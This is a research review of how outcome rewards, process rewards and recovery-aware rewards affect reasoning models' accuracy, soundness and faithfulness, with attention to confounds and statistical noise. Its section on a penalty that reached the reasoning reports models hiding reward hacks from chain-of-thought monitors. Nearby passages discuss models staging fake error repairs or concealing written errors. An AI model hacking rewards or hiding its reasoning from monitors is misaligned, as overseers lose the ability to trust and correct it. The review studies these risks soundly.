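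Rewarding each stretch of reasoning separately gives a stronger learning signal on long problems. If a problem has *n* stages and the model passes each with probability *p*, the signal-to-noise ratio of the outcome-reward update shrinks in proportion to *p*^(*n*/2). With *p* = 0.8, going from 10 stages to 40 reduces the ratio by a factor of about 28. With separate rewards, under certain conditions, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log *n*, which is a factor of about 1.6 over the same range. Fu and colleagues found that outcome-only training made no progress on mathematics problems their model almost never solved, while rewarding each stretch raised the success rate, especially when the model had more tokens to work with.

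This reduces the training needed to learn recovery, which is different from making each recovery shorter. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* makes a similar claim about training data. Its reward marks as correct the steps where the model notices a mistake, so that training doesn't suppress reflection. With only 700 training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points on AIME 2024, and with 1,800 it gained 6.0. Neither reward penalizes length, so a model trained on either could still take a long route to the answer.

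## Does paying for recovery make the written reasoning sounder or more faithful?

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. If it wrote 17 × 4 = 58 and then 340 + 58 = 408, the two mistakes would cancel out, and the trace would receive the same outcome reward as a flawless one.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of training on final answers with training on reasoning steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. One copy started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. They fine-tuned it on the solutions with the right final answer, then repeated the cycle. They trained a second copy to imitate every step of human-written solutions.

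In the tests, each copy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a learned scorer picked one. For each model, annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions that had the right answer.

| Training | How the test solution was picked | Correct answers with a wrong step (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitation | Vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
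| Imitation, then final answers | Vote | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Imitation | Scorer trained on final answers | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Scorer trained on final answers | Same scorer | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Imitation, then scorer trained on final answers | Same scorer | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Imitation, then scorer trained on human step labels | Same scorer | 3.8 | 12.9 |

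The first two models were about equally accurate, but correct solutions from the one trained on final answers were about 1.7 times as likely to contain a wrong step. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but the ratio is similar whether the count includes only mistakes that both marked (7.9% versus 4.8% of correct solutions) or any mistake that either marked (31.7% versus 18.0%).

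This doesn't show that the outcome reward made the reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues didn't measure the first model's step errors before training, though they mention that its early samples contained many. When they trained the imitation model further on final answers, its step-error rate barely changed, from 11.4% to 12.1%. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer seem mostly to have persisted under the outcome reward.

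The scorers produced a more surprising result. The scorer trained on final answers agreed with human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the scorer than working out the answer internally. When they trained a model on the solutions this scorer ranked highest, instead of on every solution with the right answer, the rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a reward can improve soundness without human step labels. (With 200 solutions per model, 5.5%, 3.8% and 3.4% are too close to rank.)

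None of these methods rewarded recovery. Uesato and colleagues also expect mathematics to be a favourable case for outcome rewards, because wrong steps there usually lead to wrong answers.

### Traces that leave out the work

A trace with hardly any steps can pass a check that only counts wrong steps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a trace contains enough to support its answer. They deleted the answer from the trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two answers matched. This test is lenient because a trace can point clearly to an answer and still skip steps or contain errors.

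Training the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and symbol manipulation, lowered sufficiency on 17 of them. On geometry problems, the traces began to include slopes, line equations and a computed intersection. On a task that requires a series of changes to a matrix, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to outlines of the operations and left out the intermediate matrices. Sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

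The starting model mattered here, as it did for backtracking. Tasks with sufficient traces before training tended to have them afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.62). For eight tasks on which sufficiency had collapsed, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces per task from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After the same outcome-only training, sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the fine-tuning, and accuracy was also higher.

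*FaithRL* (2026) similarly reports that a step-level reward steadily raised the share of steps that the available evidence strictly supported, while GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. *FaithRL* calls this property faithfulness, but it is closer to soundness, because it concerns whether a step is justified, not whether it reports the model's actual computation. The method also trains directly for this property, so some improvement was likely.

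### Rewarding a model for judging its own proof

Most proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning. They report that models rewarded for correct final answers often write invalid proofs and approve obviously flawed ones. They trained their own model at DeepSeek-AI with rewards for both proving theorems and accurately assessing its own proofs.

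They began by training a verifier. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The verifier had to describe any faults and predict the score, and its reward depended on how close its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

This left a loophole, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults. Fan and colleagues' results raised the same worry, that a model can reach a correct verdict without finding the real error. For the same reason, *S²R*'s gains in verification accuracy are only limited evidence of sounder reasoning. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model that judged whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Adding that judgement to the reward raised the second model's average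 quality rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

They then trained the model that writes the proofs. It produces a proof followed by an evaluation of that proof, and a correctly formatted response earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the model's own score for it, and *m* is the quality of the model's written evaluation. If *m* is 1, the rewards are:

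| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for fixing the flaw before it submits. It has no incentive to make mistakes in order to report them, because a fatally flawed proof scores lower than any correct proof even if the model reports the flaw perfectly. In this sense the reward is recovery-aware, because it encourages detection directly and repair through the score of the finished proof.

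The weak point is the verifier. If it misses a real flaw and scores the proof 1, a model that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 loses 0.24 in reward. Strictly speaking, the reward encourages the model to match the verifier's score.

The resulting model wrote sound proofs of hard problems. Given a large amount of computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It started with 64 proofs per problem, collected 64 evaluations of each, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scoring.

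The model's self-assessments were useful too. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, its average proof improved as it got more chances to revise its work, up to seven. The proofs it rated highest were also much better than its average proof. However, the trained verifier that graded this experiment was also the source of the reward.

Shao and colleagues compared their model with systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which differ from it in many ways. Their main experiments included neither an outcome-only version nor a version trained without the self-assessment term. An outcome-only version would make little sense for most proofs, which have no final answer to reward. Removing only the self-assessment term would be more informative, because the reward for rigorous proofs already encourages soundness. The nearest evidence is their remark that, before they added this term, the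 model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The prompt also describes the grading and includes an instruction to fix every problem the model can find, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Even a flawless proof can misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion. Shao and colleagues call a self-evaluation faithful if it accurately judges the proof's quality, even if it doesn't reveal what produced the proof.

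Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a full account of the model's internal computation to compare with the text. Yu and colleagues tested one requirement, that the answer should depend on the trace. They cut each trace off after every token and had the model answer at once, much as Qu and colleagues did to measure progress. Their score, causal importance of reasoning, is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

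where *T* is the number of tokens in the trace, *p_k* is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first *k* of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the model is as sure of 408 near the start of its working as at the end, and everywhere in between, the score is zero. If it becomes sure only near the end, the score is high.

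Outcome-only training lowered this score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks the score finished below 0.1. To test whether the traces improved accuracy, Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without any written reasoning. The reasoning models were on average about 5 points less accurate than these models on tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. With the outcome reward, the model had therefore learned to solve some tasks without using the trace it still wrote.

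A low score doesn't mean that the trace is false, since the model may have worked out the answer internally and then written out the same calculation. The score also drops if the second half of a trace is reflection that only confirms an answer already settled in the first half. The reflection doubles *T* but adds nothing to the sum, which halves the score without making the first half any less faithful.

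*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a cleaner test because it gives the model a known shortcut, a hint in the prompt of each arithmetic problem. In training, 75% of the hints were correct, so a model could get about 75% of the answers right by copying them. The experimenters changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the written reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, the prompt gained influence relative to the reasoning. Three changes to the training procedure largely prevented this shift, and a fourth reduced it less consistently. This is direct evidence that rewarding answers can make written reasoning less faithful during training, at least when a shortcut is available.

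Another common test is whether the model mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) inserts hints that sway a model's answers and checks whether its reasoning describes their influence. This matters to anyone monitoring a model, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. In one of its examples, a model given a hint starts to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. The hint may have changed the answer by prompting this strained reading. If so, the trace includes a real cause of the answer but omits the hint that prompted it.

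Yu and colleagues rewarded these properties directly by adding either the sufficiency score or a less compute-intensive version of the causal score to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model might have raised its sufficiency score by restating the question in the trace, so they repeated the measurement with restatements removed, and the gains remained. But the causal score is higher when the answer becomes likely only late in the trace, so a model could raise it by delaying the decisive step or by starting with a mistake that makes the right answer look unlikely.

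These added rewards favor sufficient or influential reasoning, whether or not it repairs an error. The results for SCoRe, *S²R* and MRT concern accuracy, the quality of checks and token use, so they don't show whether rewarding recovery affects faithfulness. MRT may help, because text that doesn't affect the forced answer earns no progress reward, but the text still might not describe what the model did. Reasoning models sometimes recover from an inserted error without writing down the correction, and a reward based on answers is the same whether or not the correction is written.

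### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Basing a reward on a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

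During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became roughly 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have increased from 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to about 80. Most of the added hacking would have been silent, and the large drop in vocabulary would partly reflect the model writing less about each hack it still mentioned.

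In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise, because the quoted passage gives no comparison for that figure.

Similar accidents have happened elsewhere, with less visible effects. OpenAI's graders saw the written reasoning when they scored responses in some of the training for several GPT-5 models. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the reasoning became harder to monitor, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure and would expect monitoring to suffer under enough pressure. Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about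 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function and affected three models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Google's and OpenAI's findings may differ because their scores depended on different things. Penalizing shortcuts based on the written reasoning directly affects whether the model discloses them. If the grader sees the reasoning but scores something else, the model may have little incentive to change what it writes.

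### Hidden errors and staged repairs

Google's case points to a risk in any process reward that penalises written errors. Under *S²R*'s rewards, a model that corrects 398 to 408 loses a point for its first attempt. If it had settled on 408 internally before writing anything, it would have lost none. Training can avoid this penalty by making the model err less often, as intended, or by making it write down its first guesses less often, and the score is the same either way. In the second case, the trace would look sounder but show less of how the model reached its answer.

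The comparison with Google's run is limited because ordinary arithmetic slips don't earn reward. In that run, the shortcut could earn reward and only admitting it reduced the reward, so the model gained by keeping the shortcut and dropping the admission. With an arithmetic slip, the outcome reward already favours fixing the error, and if the model needs to write the correction down in order to make it, omitting it lowers accuracy. The pressure to hide errors should therefore be strongest on problems that the model can solve without its trace, like many of those in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

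A reward for repairs also creates the opposite incentive to Google's penalty, since it rewards the model for showing an error and then correcting it. This would probably lead the model to stage repairs, writing 398 while already favouring 408, then "discovering" the mistake. Such a trace would contain a valid correction but still be unfaithful, because it reports a discovery that never took place. Deducting as much for the error as the repair earns removes the incentive to stage one, but it again penalises written errors.

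How much the wording of a check matters depends on how the reward is computed. SCoRe's bonus and MRT's progress reward depend only on answers, so rephrasing a check does not by itself increase the reward. A learned scorer or a language-model judge scores the wording too, and may reward a check that merely sounds careful. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses such judges, but they grade the finished proof and the evaluation attached to it, so the model can make and correct mistakes in its earlier working without having to make that working look good.

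## Do the reported gains come from the reward or from something else that changed?

A study that introduces a new reward often changes other things too, such as the positions from which the model practises, the examples it learns from first, or the amount of computation. Any of these could produce the reported gain. Practice is a likely cause, because Wei and Kim's gradient implies that a model learns little about positions it seldom enters. One can test this by giving the model more practice at recovery without changing the reward.

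### Practice from failure states

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. Under standard GRPO, every attempt starts on a clean machine. *ReTerm* starts some attempts from a failure state, meaning the machine as a failed attempt left it and the record of what the agent did. Each update uses 16 attempts at each of eight fresh tasks and 16 from each of two failure states. The failures come from the agent's own recent attempts, so it practises on the kinds of mistake it currently makes.

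The reward depends only on whether the tests pass at the end. The training code compares attempts that start from a failure state only with other attempts from the same state. Because the original mistake is part of the prompt, a successful repair can't reinforce it, which avoids one weakness of outcome rewards.

In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that accepts connections on a particular port, but an earlier attempt had left a process using that port. The agent trained with standard GRPO kept relaunching the machine with different options and got the same error. The ReTerm agent looked up which process was using the port, stopped it, and relaunched the machine successfully.

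Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues gave their 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a warm start. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 recoveries in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took over from the smaller model's failed attempts. The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, were:

| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8 |
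| Standard GRPO | 28.0 |
| ReTerm | 34.8 |

Xie and colleagues say the standard GRPO run replaced only the last stage, which implies it had the same warm start. If so, the stronger model's examples account for 5.6 of the 14.6 points gained, and starting from failure states added 6.8 points over standard GRPO. Xie and colleagues don't say whether the standard run received extra fresh tasks in place of the failure states. If it didn't, ReTerm generated 25% more attempts per update.

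They also had a language model judge how often each agent recovered from its errors during ordinary attempts, and checked the judgements by hand. ReTerm recovered more often than both standard GRPO and the starting model from all five types of error: planning, command use, implementation, verification, and time and resource management. But it recovered at most 32% of the time from every type except command use. The scoring rules favour more successful agents, because the judge could not mark an error as unresolved if the task passed its tests.

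In training, the prompt for a failure state includes a warning that the agent's previous attempt failed, so the agent practises locating and repairing errors more than detecting them. The ordinary attempts in the test had no such warning, so the gains there suggest that the practice helped even when the agent had to notice the problem itself.

### How much the error message helps

In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to train models that call software tools. When a model makes a faulty call, the training code adds the call and an error message to the conversation, then samples a new group of attempts from there. The reward depends on how well each call matches a reference call, with partial credit for matching arguments, and includes terms for format and length. First attempts and retries are scored by the same rule, with no bonus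 for correcting an error.

The experiments tested two kinds of message. One was a fixed instruction to check the format, function name and parameters. The other was written by a 32-billion-parameter model given both the faulty call and the correct one. The scores below are percentages on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model | Standard GRPO | Retries with fixed message | Retries with specific message |
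|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

Retrying after a fixed message added about one point, and the specific messages added roughly three more. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra information about the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' example message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", states the correct value, even though they wanted messages that didn't reveal the answer. Two annotators judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages met this standard.

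The method improved recovery in particular. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate after an error was an average of 5.7 points higher than with standard GRPO, while its success rate without errors was 1.75 points higher.

### Avoiding errors and repairing them

A model can also do better after an error because it has improved at the task in general. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separated learning to avoid errors from learning to repair them. The study used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg, in which a program can compute the shortest way to finish from any position. An action counted as a pivotal mistake if it lengthened that route or made the task impossible.

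Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those failures contained a pivotal mistake. When the researchers replayed the 72 failures without intervening, the model succeeded 8% of the time. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right actions for the next two turns worked almost as well, at 58%. So most of these mistakes could still be repaired right after the model made them.

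PivotOPD adds a teacher's guidance to an outcome reward. Wherever the model seems to have made a mistake, the teacher suggests a better action for that turn and further actions for the turns that follow. The model receives each action as a hint, and training makes it more likely to act that way without the hint. Preventive training covers the turn with the mistake, and recovery training covers the turns after it.

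He and colleagues then had each version of the model continue from just after the 72 mistakes, eight times each:

| Training | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| Standard distillation | 20.3 |
| PivotOPD, preventive training only | 45.8 |
| PivotOPD, preventive and recovery training | 72.7 |

(Standard distillation also trains the model towards its own hinted answers, but doesn't concentrate on pivotal mistakes.)

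Learning to avoid mistakes thus made the model much better at repairing them, perhaps because the right move after a mistake is often an ordinary good move. In one replay, the model had picked up a tomato instead of an egg, and it only had to put the tomato down and fetch the egg. Direct training on repairs added another 27 points. However, that part of the gain is little evidence about outcome rewards, because a teacher who names the repair gives the model much the same guidance as a recovery-aware reward.

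Better repair had little effect on overall success in ALFWorld. A 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 72.5% of tasks with preventive training alone and 73.7% with both preventive and recovery training. The preventive signal also had 100 times as much weight in the preventive-only version, so the two versions differed in more than recovery training. The effect was larger in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where recovery training raised the best validation score by 21.5 points. The paper also reports a gain of 3.2 points on real software bugs, but that run included no recovery training.

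### Changing practice and reward separately

*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the two influences separately. Its 2-billion-parameter model uses images to choose a robot arm's next action. The reward for moving an object includes the change in task progress minus any penalties for misplaced or wrongly grasped objects. Correcting a misplaced object therefore earns credit, which makes the reward recovery-aware.

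All versions started from the same fine-tuned model, which had already seen examples of recovery. The test placed each version in 501 error states and measured whether it corrected the error and whether it then finished the task cleanly.

| Version | Corrected the error (%) | Also finished cleanly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.5 | 8.6 |
| Full method | 65.5 | 22.2 |
| No practice from error states | 39.1 | 11.6 |
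| No reward for individual actions | 57.7 | 12.6 |
| GRPO with one advantage per attempt | 49.7 | 5.0 |

Without practice from error states, reinforcement learning did not improve the model's ability to correct errors, even with the recovery-aware reward. With that practice but no reward for individual actions, the model achieved about two thirds of the full improvement in correcting errors, but only about three tenths of the improvement in finishing cleanly. This version still received a reward for locating objects in each image, and the method has a separate rule that adjusts an action's advantage according to whether the action improved the scene, so the model wasn't trained on outcomes alone.

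Recovery can therefore improve a good deal without a recovery-aware reward if the model practises on errors it can sometimes repair. ReTerm is the clearest example, though its agent still failed to recover from most of its errors. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a reward for each action matters more for completing the task properly after the immediate error is fixed. When a study adds both practice and a new reward, the whole gain can't be credited to the reward.

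### Beating imitation is not the same as beating an outcome reward

Some papers on teaching recovery compare their method only with supervised training on good solutions. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to choose between continuing, finishing, and returning to a numbered earlier step. They used an exact checker to identify failed branches, then turned those branches into supervised examples of where to go back. They did not use reinforcement learning.

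The main test is a hidden graph in which the model sees only the moves available from its current position and may discover a dead end several moves later. A 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of the graphs after training on successful paths alone, and 76.5% after training that included failed branches. On small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 65% to 82%.

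These are large gains, but successful paths contain no examples of retreat. For a similar search problem, Wei and Kim proved that a model can learn to retreat from an outcome reward with a penalty for each step. Such training was probably feasible on the hidden graphs too. If the model trained on successful paths had a 3.8% chance of solving each graph, about 46% of its groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success. Beresnev and colleagues didn't try it, so their result shows that failed branches are useful training data but doesn't establish whether a model must be explicitly taught to retreat.

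On Sudoku, extra training on failed branches made the model choose better points to backtrack to, but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, also used supervised training. They cut a model's failed solutions in half, sampled five new continuations from each first half, and kept those that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned the model on these continuations, without training it to reproduce the first half. The comparison model learned from the same number of its own fully correct solutions, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

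Training the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on ordinary correct solutions raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 34.7%, while training it on recoveries raised it to 37.5%. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 46.7% with ordinary correct solutions and to 47.8% with recoveries. Most of the improvement on both tests therefore came without any recovery data.

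The remaining gain may not come from learning to repair errors either. Chen and colleagues assume that the first half of a failed solution is likely to contain a mistake, but many solutions go wrong later. If the gain came from practice at repairing errors, a later cut might help more, because the part that was kept would contain the mistake more often. Cutting at three quarters of the length raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but it lowered accuracy on five of the other six tests and left the sixth unchanged. The recovery data also came only from problems the model had failed at least once, so those problems were probably harder than the ones in the comparison data.

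Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses final answers to keep only correct solutions. But it doesn't make failed attempts less likely, and this version doesn't sample new attempts as the model improves. GRPO does both, so beating rejection sampling doesn't show that a method would beat GRPO.

### What the model knew beforehand

A warm start can account for most of an improvement that readers might attribute to the reward. In *S²R*, the outcome-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B made about 88% of its average gain during the warm start, before it received any reward. The abstract's headline result, a rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500, comes entirely from the warm start.

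The specific check-and-retry habits taught in the warm start may not have mattered much. When Ma and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of long solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, it averaged 58.4%, less than a point below its score after their own warm start. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 39.5% after training on the QwQ solutions and 36.7% after training on the check-and-retry examples. Adding process rewards to the warm start raised the Llama model to 38.2%, still below its score with the QwQ solutions.

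The starting model also affects how much each stage contributes. The *S²R* warm start produced most of the improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but added only 0.1 points to Llama's average, so nearly all of Llama's improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Most of the experiments on recovery use Qwen models, which, before any such training, tend to check their work more than Llama models do. Many others use models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. These include MRT's main tests and *Reflective Recovery*, so their starting models had already absorbed habits that outcome-based training had strengthened in DeepSeek-R1. A reward that refines those habits might do little for a model that lacks them. PivotOPD does test a model from a different family, Nemotron, but that was the test on software bugs, which involved no recovery training.

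### Equal problems, unequal computation

Two models trained on the same problems for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. MRT, for example, has to sample extra continuations. In its supervised version, it estimates the value of each partial trace from 20 forced answers, so a trace with 10 episodes needs about 200. Forced answers are short, but outcome-only training doesn't need them. Singh and colleagues' negative result for step-level rewards, by contrast, comes from a comparison at equal training time.

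Zhang and colleagues tested whether Fission-GRPO's advantage came only from extra training. When both methods were trained for 312 updates, standard GRPO scored 43.75% and Fission-GRPO scored 46.12%. After 432 updates, the scores were 41.75% and 46.75%. Extra updates therefore don't explain the gain, although the update count excludes the computation used by the 32-billion-parameter model that writes the error messages.

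PivotOPD's comparisons use the same number of training steps, but its steps take longer. On He and colleagues' hardware, a GRPO step with the 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 367 seconds. Training on one turn after each mistake added 12% to that time, and training on two, as in the ALFWorld runs, added 94% because the code had to replay the environment to reach the second turn. Neither figure includes the time the teacher spent looking for mistakes.

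In the time PivotOPD took to train, GRPO could have run for nearly twice as many steps. But GRPO completed only 42.7% of ALFWorld tasks, 31 points fewer than PivotOPD, so extra training time seems unlikely to close the whole gap. The gains could also come from the teacher's knowledge. When the 8-billion-parameter model acted as its own teacher, PivotOPD still beat every competing method, but its ALFWorld score was about 10 points lower than with the larger teacher.

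### How large a difference has to be

Many of the differences between rewards are small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. If a model answers *n* questions once each and gets a fraction *p* right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In *S²R*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 with process rewards and 23.3% with the outcome reward. The test has only 30 questions, so the model got eight right with process rewards and seven with the outcome reward. At 25% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.25 × 0.75/30), or about 8 points, so the difference is too small to show which reward is better.

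The standard error of a difference between two scores is larger still. If the two scores are independent, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

| Comparison | Test items | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S²R*: process against outcome rewards, AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| ReTerm against standard GRPO | 89 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Fission-GRPO with fixed message against GRPO, 8B | 800 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
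| Fission-GRPO with specific message against GRPO, 8B | 800 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Robot planner with and without action reward, clean finish | 501 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Robot planner with and without practice, error corrected | 501 | 26.4 | 3.0 |

These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because both models in each pair faced the same items. Even so, ReTerm's advantage over standard GRPO is six tasks and could easily be chance. Its overall improvement is much less likely to be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the agent improved from 45.2% to 58.4%, or about four standard errors. Xie and colleagues report no standard GRPO score on that benchmark, however. The robot planner's results are well beyond what noise in the test would explain.

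A simple average over several benchmarks can still be noisy, because it gives a 30-question exam as much weight as a test with more than a thousand questions. In *S²R*, AIME and the 40-question AMC 2023 alone give the seven-benchmark average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the outcome reward's 0.4-point lead in that average.

Asking each question many times reduces the luck involved in sampling answers, but it leaves the luck in which 30 questions the exam happens to contain. It also leaves differences between training runs. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds see different rollouts and end as different models. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of *σ* and each method has *s* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

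$$\sigma\sqrt{2/s}$$

If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, for example, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run each and 0.8 with three runs each. MRT's lead of about one point over GRPO could then come from a single lucky run.

*Reflective Recovery* contains a possible example of such variation. Its comparison model scored 35.3% on AIME 2025 after training on 8,000 correct solutions, but only 30.0% after training on 10,000. Chen and colleagues call this "scaling collapse" and attribute it to the lack of error recovery in the data. They sampled 32 answers per question, which limits the standard error from sampling to about 1.6 points per score, so the two models probably did differ. But they report only one score for each amount of data, so an unlucky training run could also plausibly explain the drop. The 5.3-point drop is nearly twice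 the 2.8-point advantage of recovery data in their main comparison.

Repeated runs help rule out chance differences in training only if the model is retrained each time. He et al. averaged each experiment over three seeds. Beresnev et al. also report averages over three runs, but the standard deviation on Blocksworld, a block-stacking task with 2,740 test problems, was only 0.12 percentage points, or about three problems. Separately trained models would rarely agree so closely, so these runs were probably repeated tests of the same model.

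None of the main comparisons controls for every alternative explanation:

| Comparison | Outcome-rewarded rival | Same starting point | Equal training computation | Model outside the Qwen family | Several training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTerm, Xie and colleagues | Yes | Apparently | Unclear | No | No |
| Fission-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Equal updates | No | No |
| PivotOPD, He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Equal steps, unequal time | Not for recovery training | Three seeds |
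| Robot planner, Wang and colleagues | Only in part | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| *Reflective Recovery*, Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | Equal data, extra sampling | No | No |
| *S²R*, Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, Llama | No |
| MRT | Yes | Yes | Unclear, extra continuations | Llama, in a side experiment | No |
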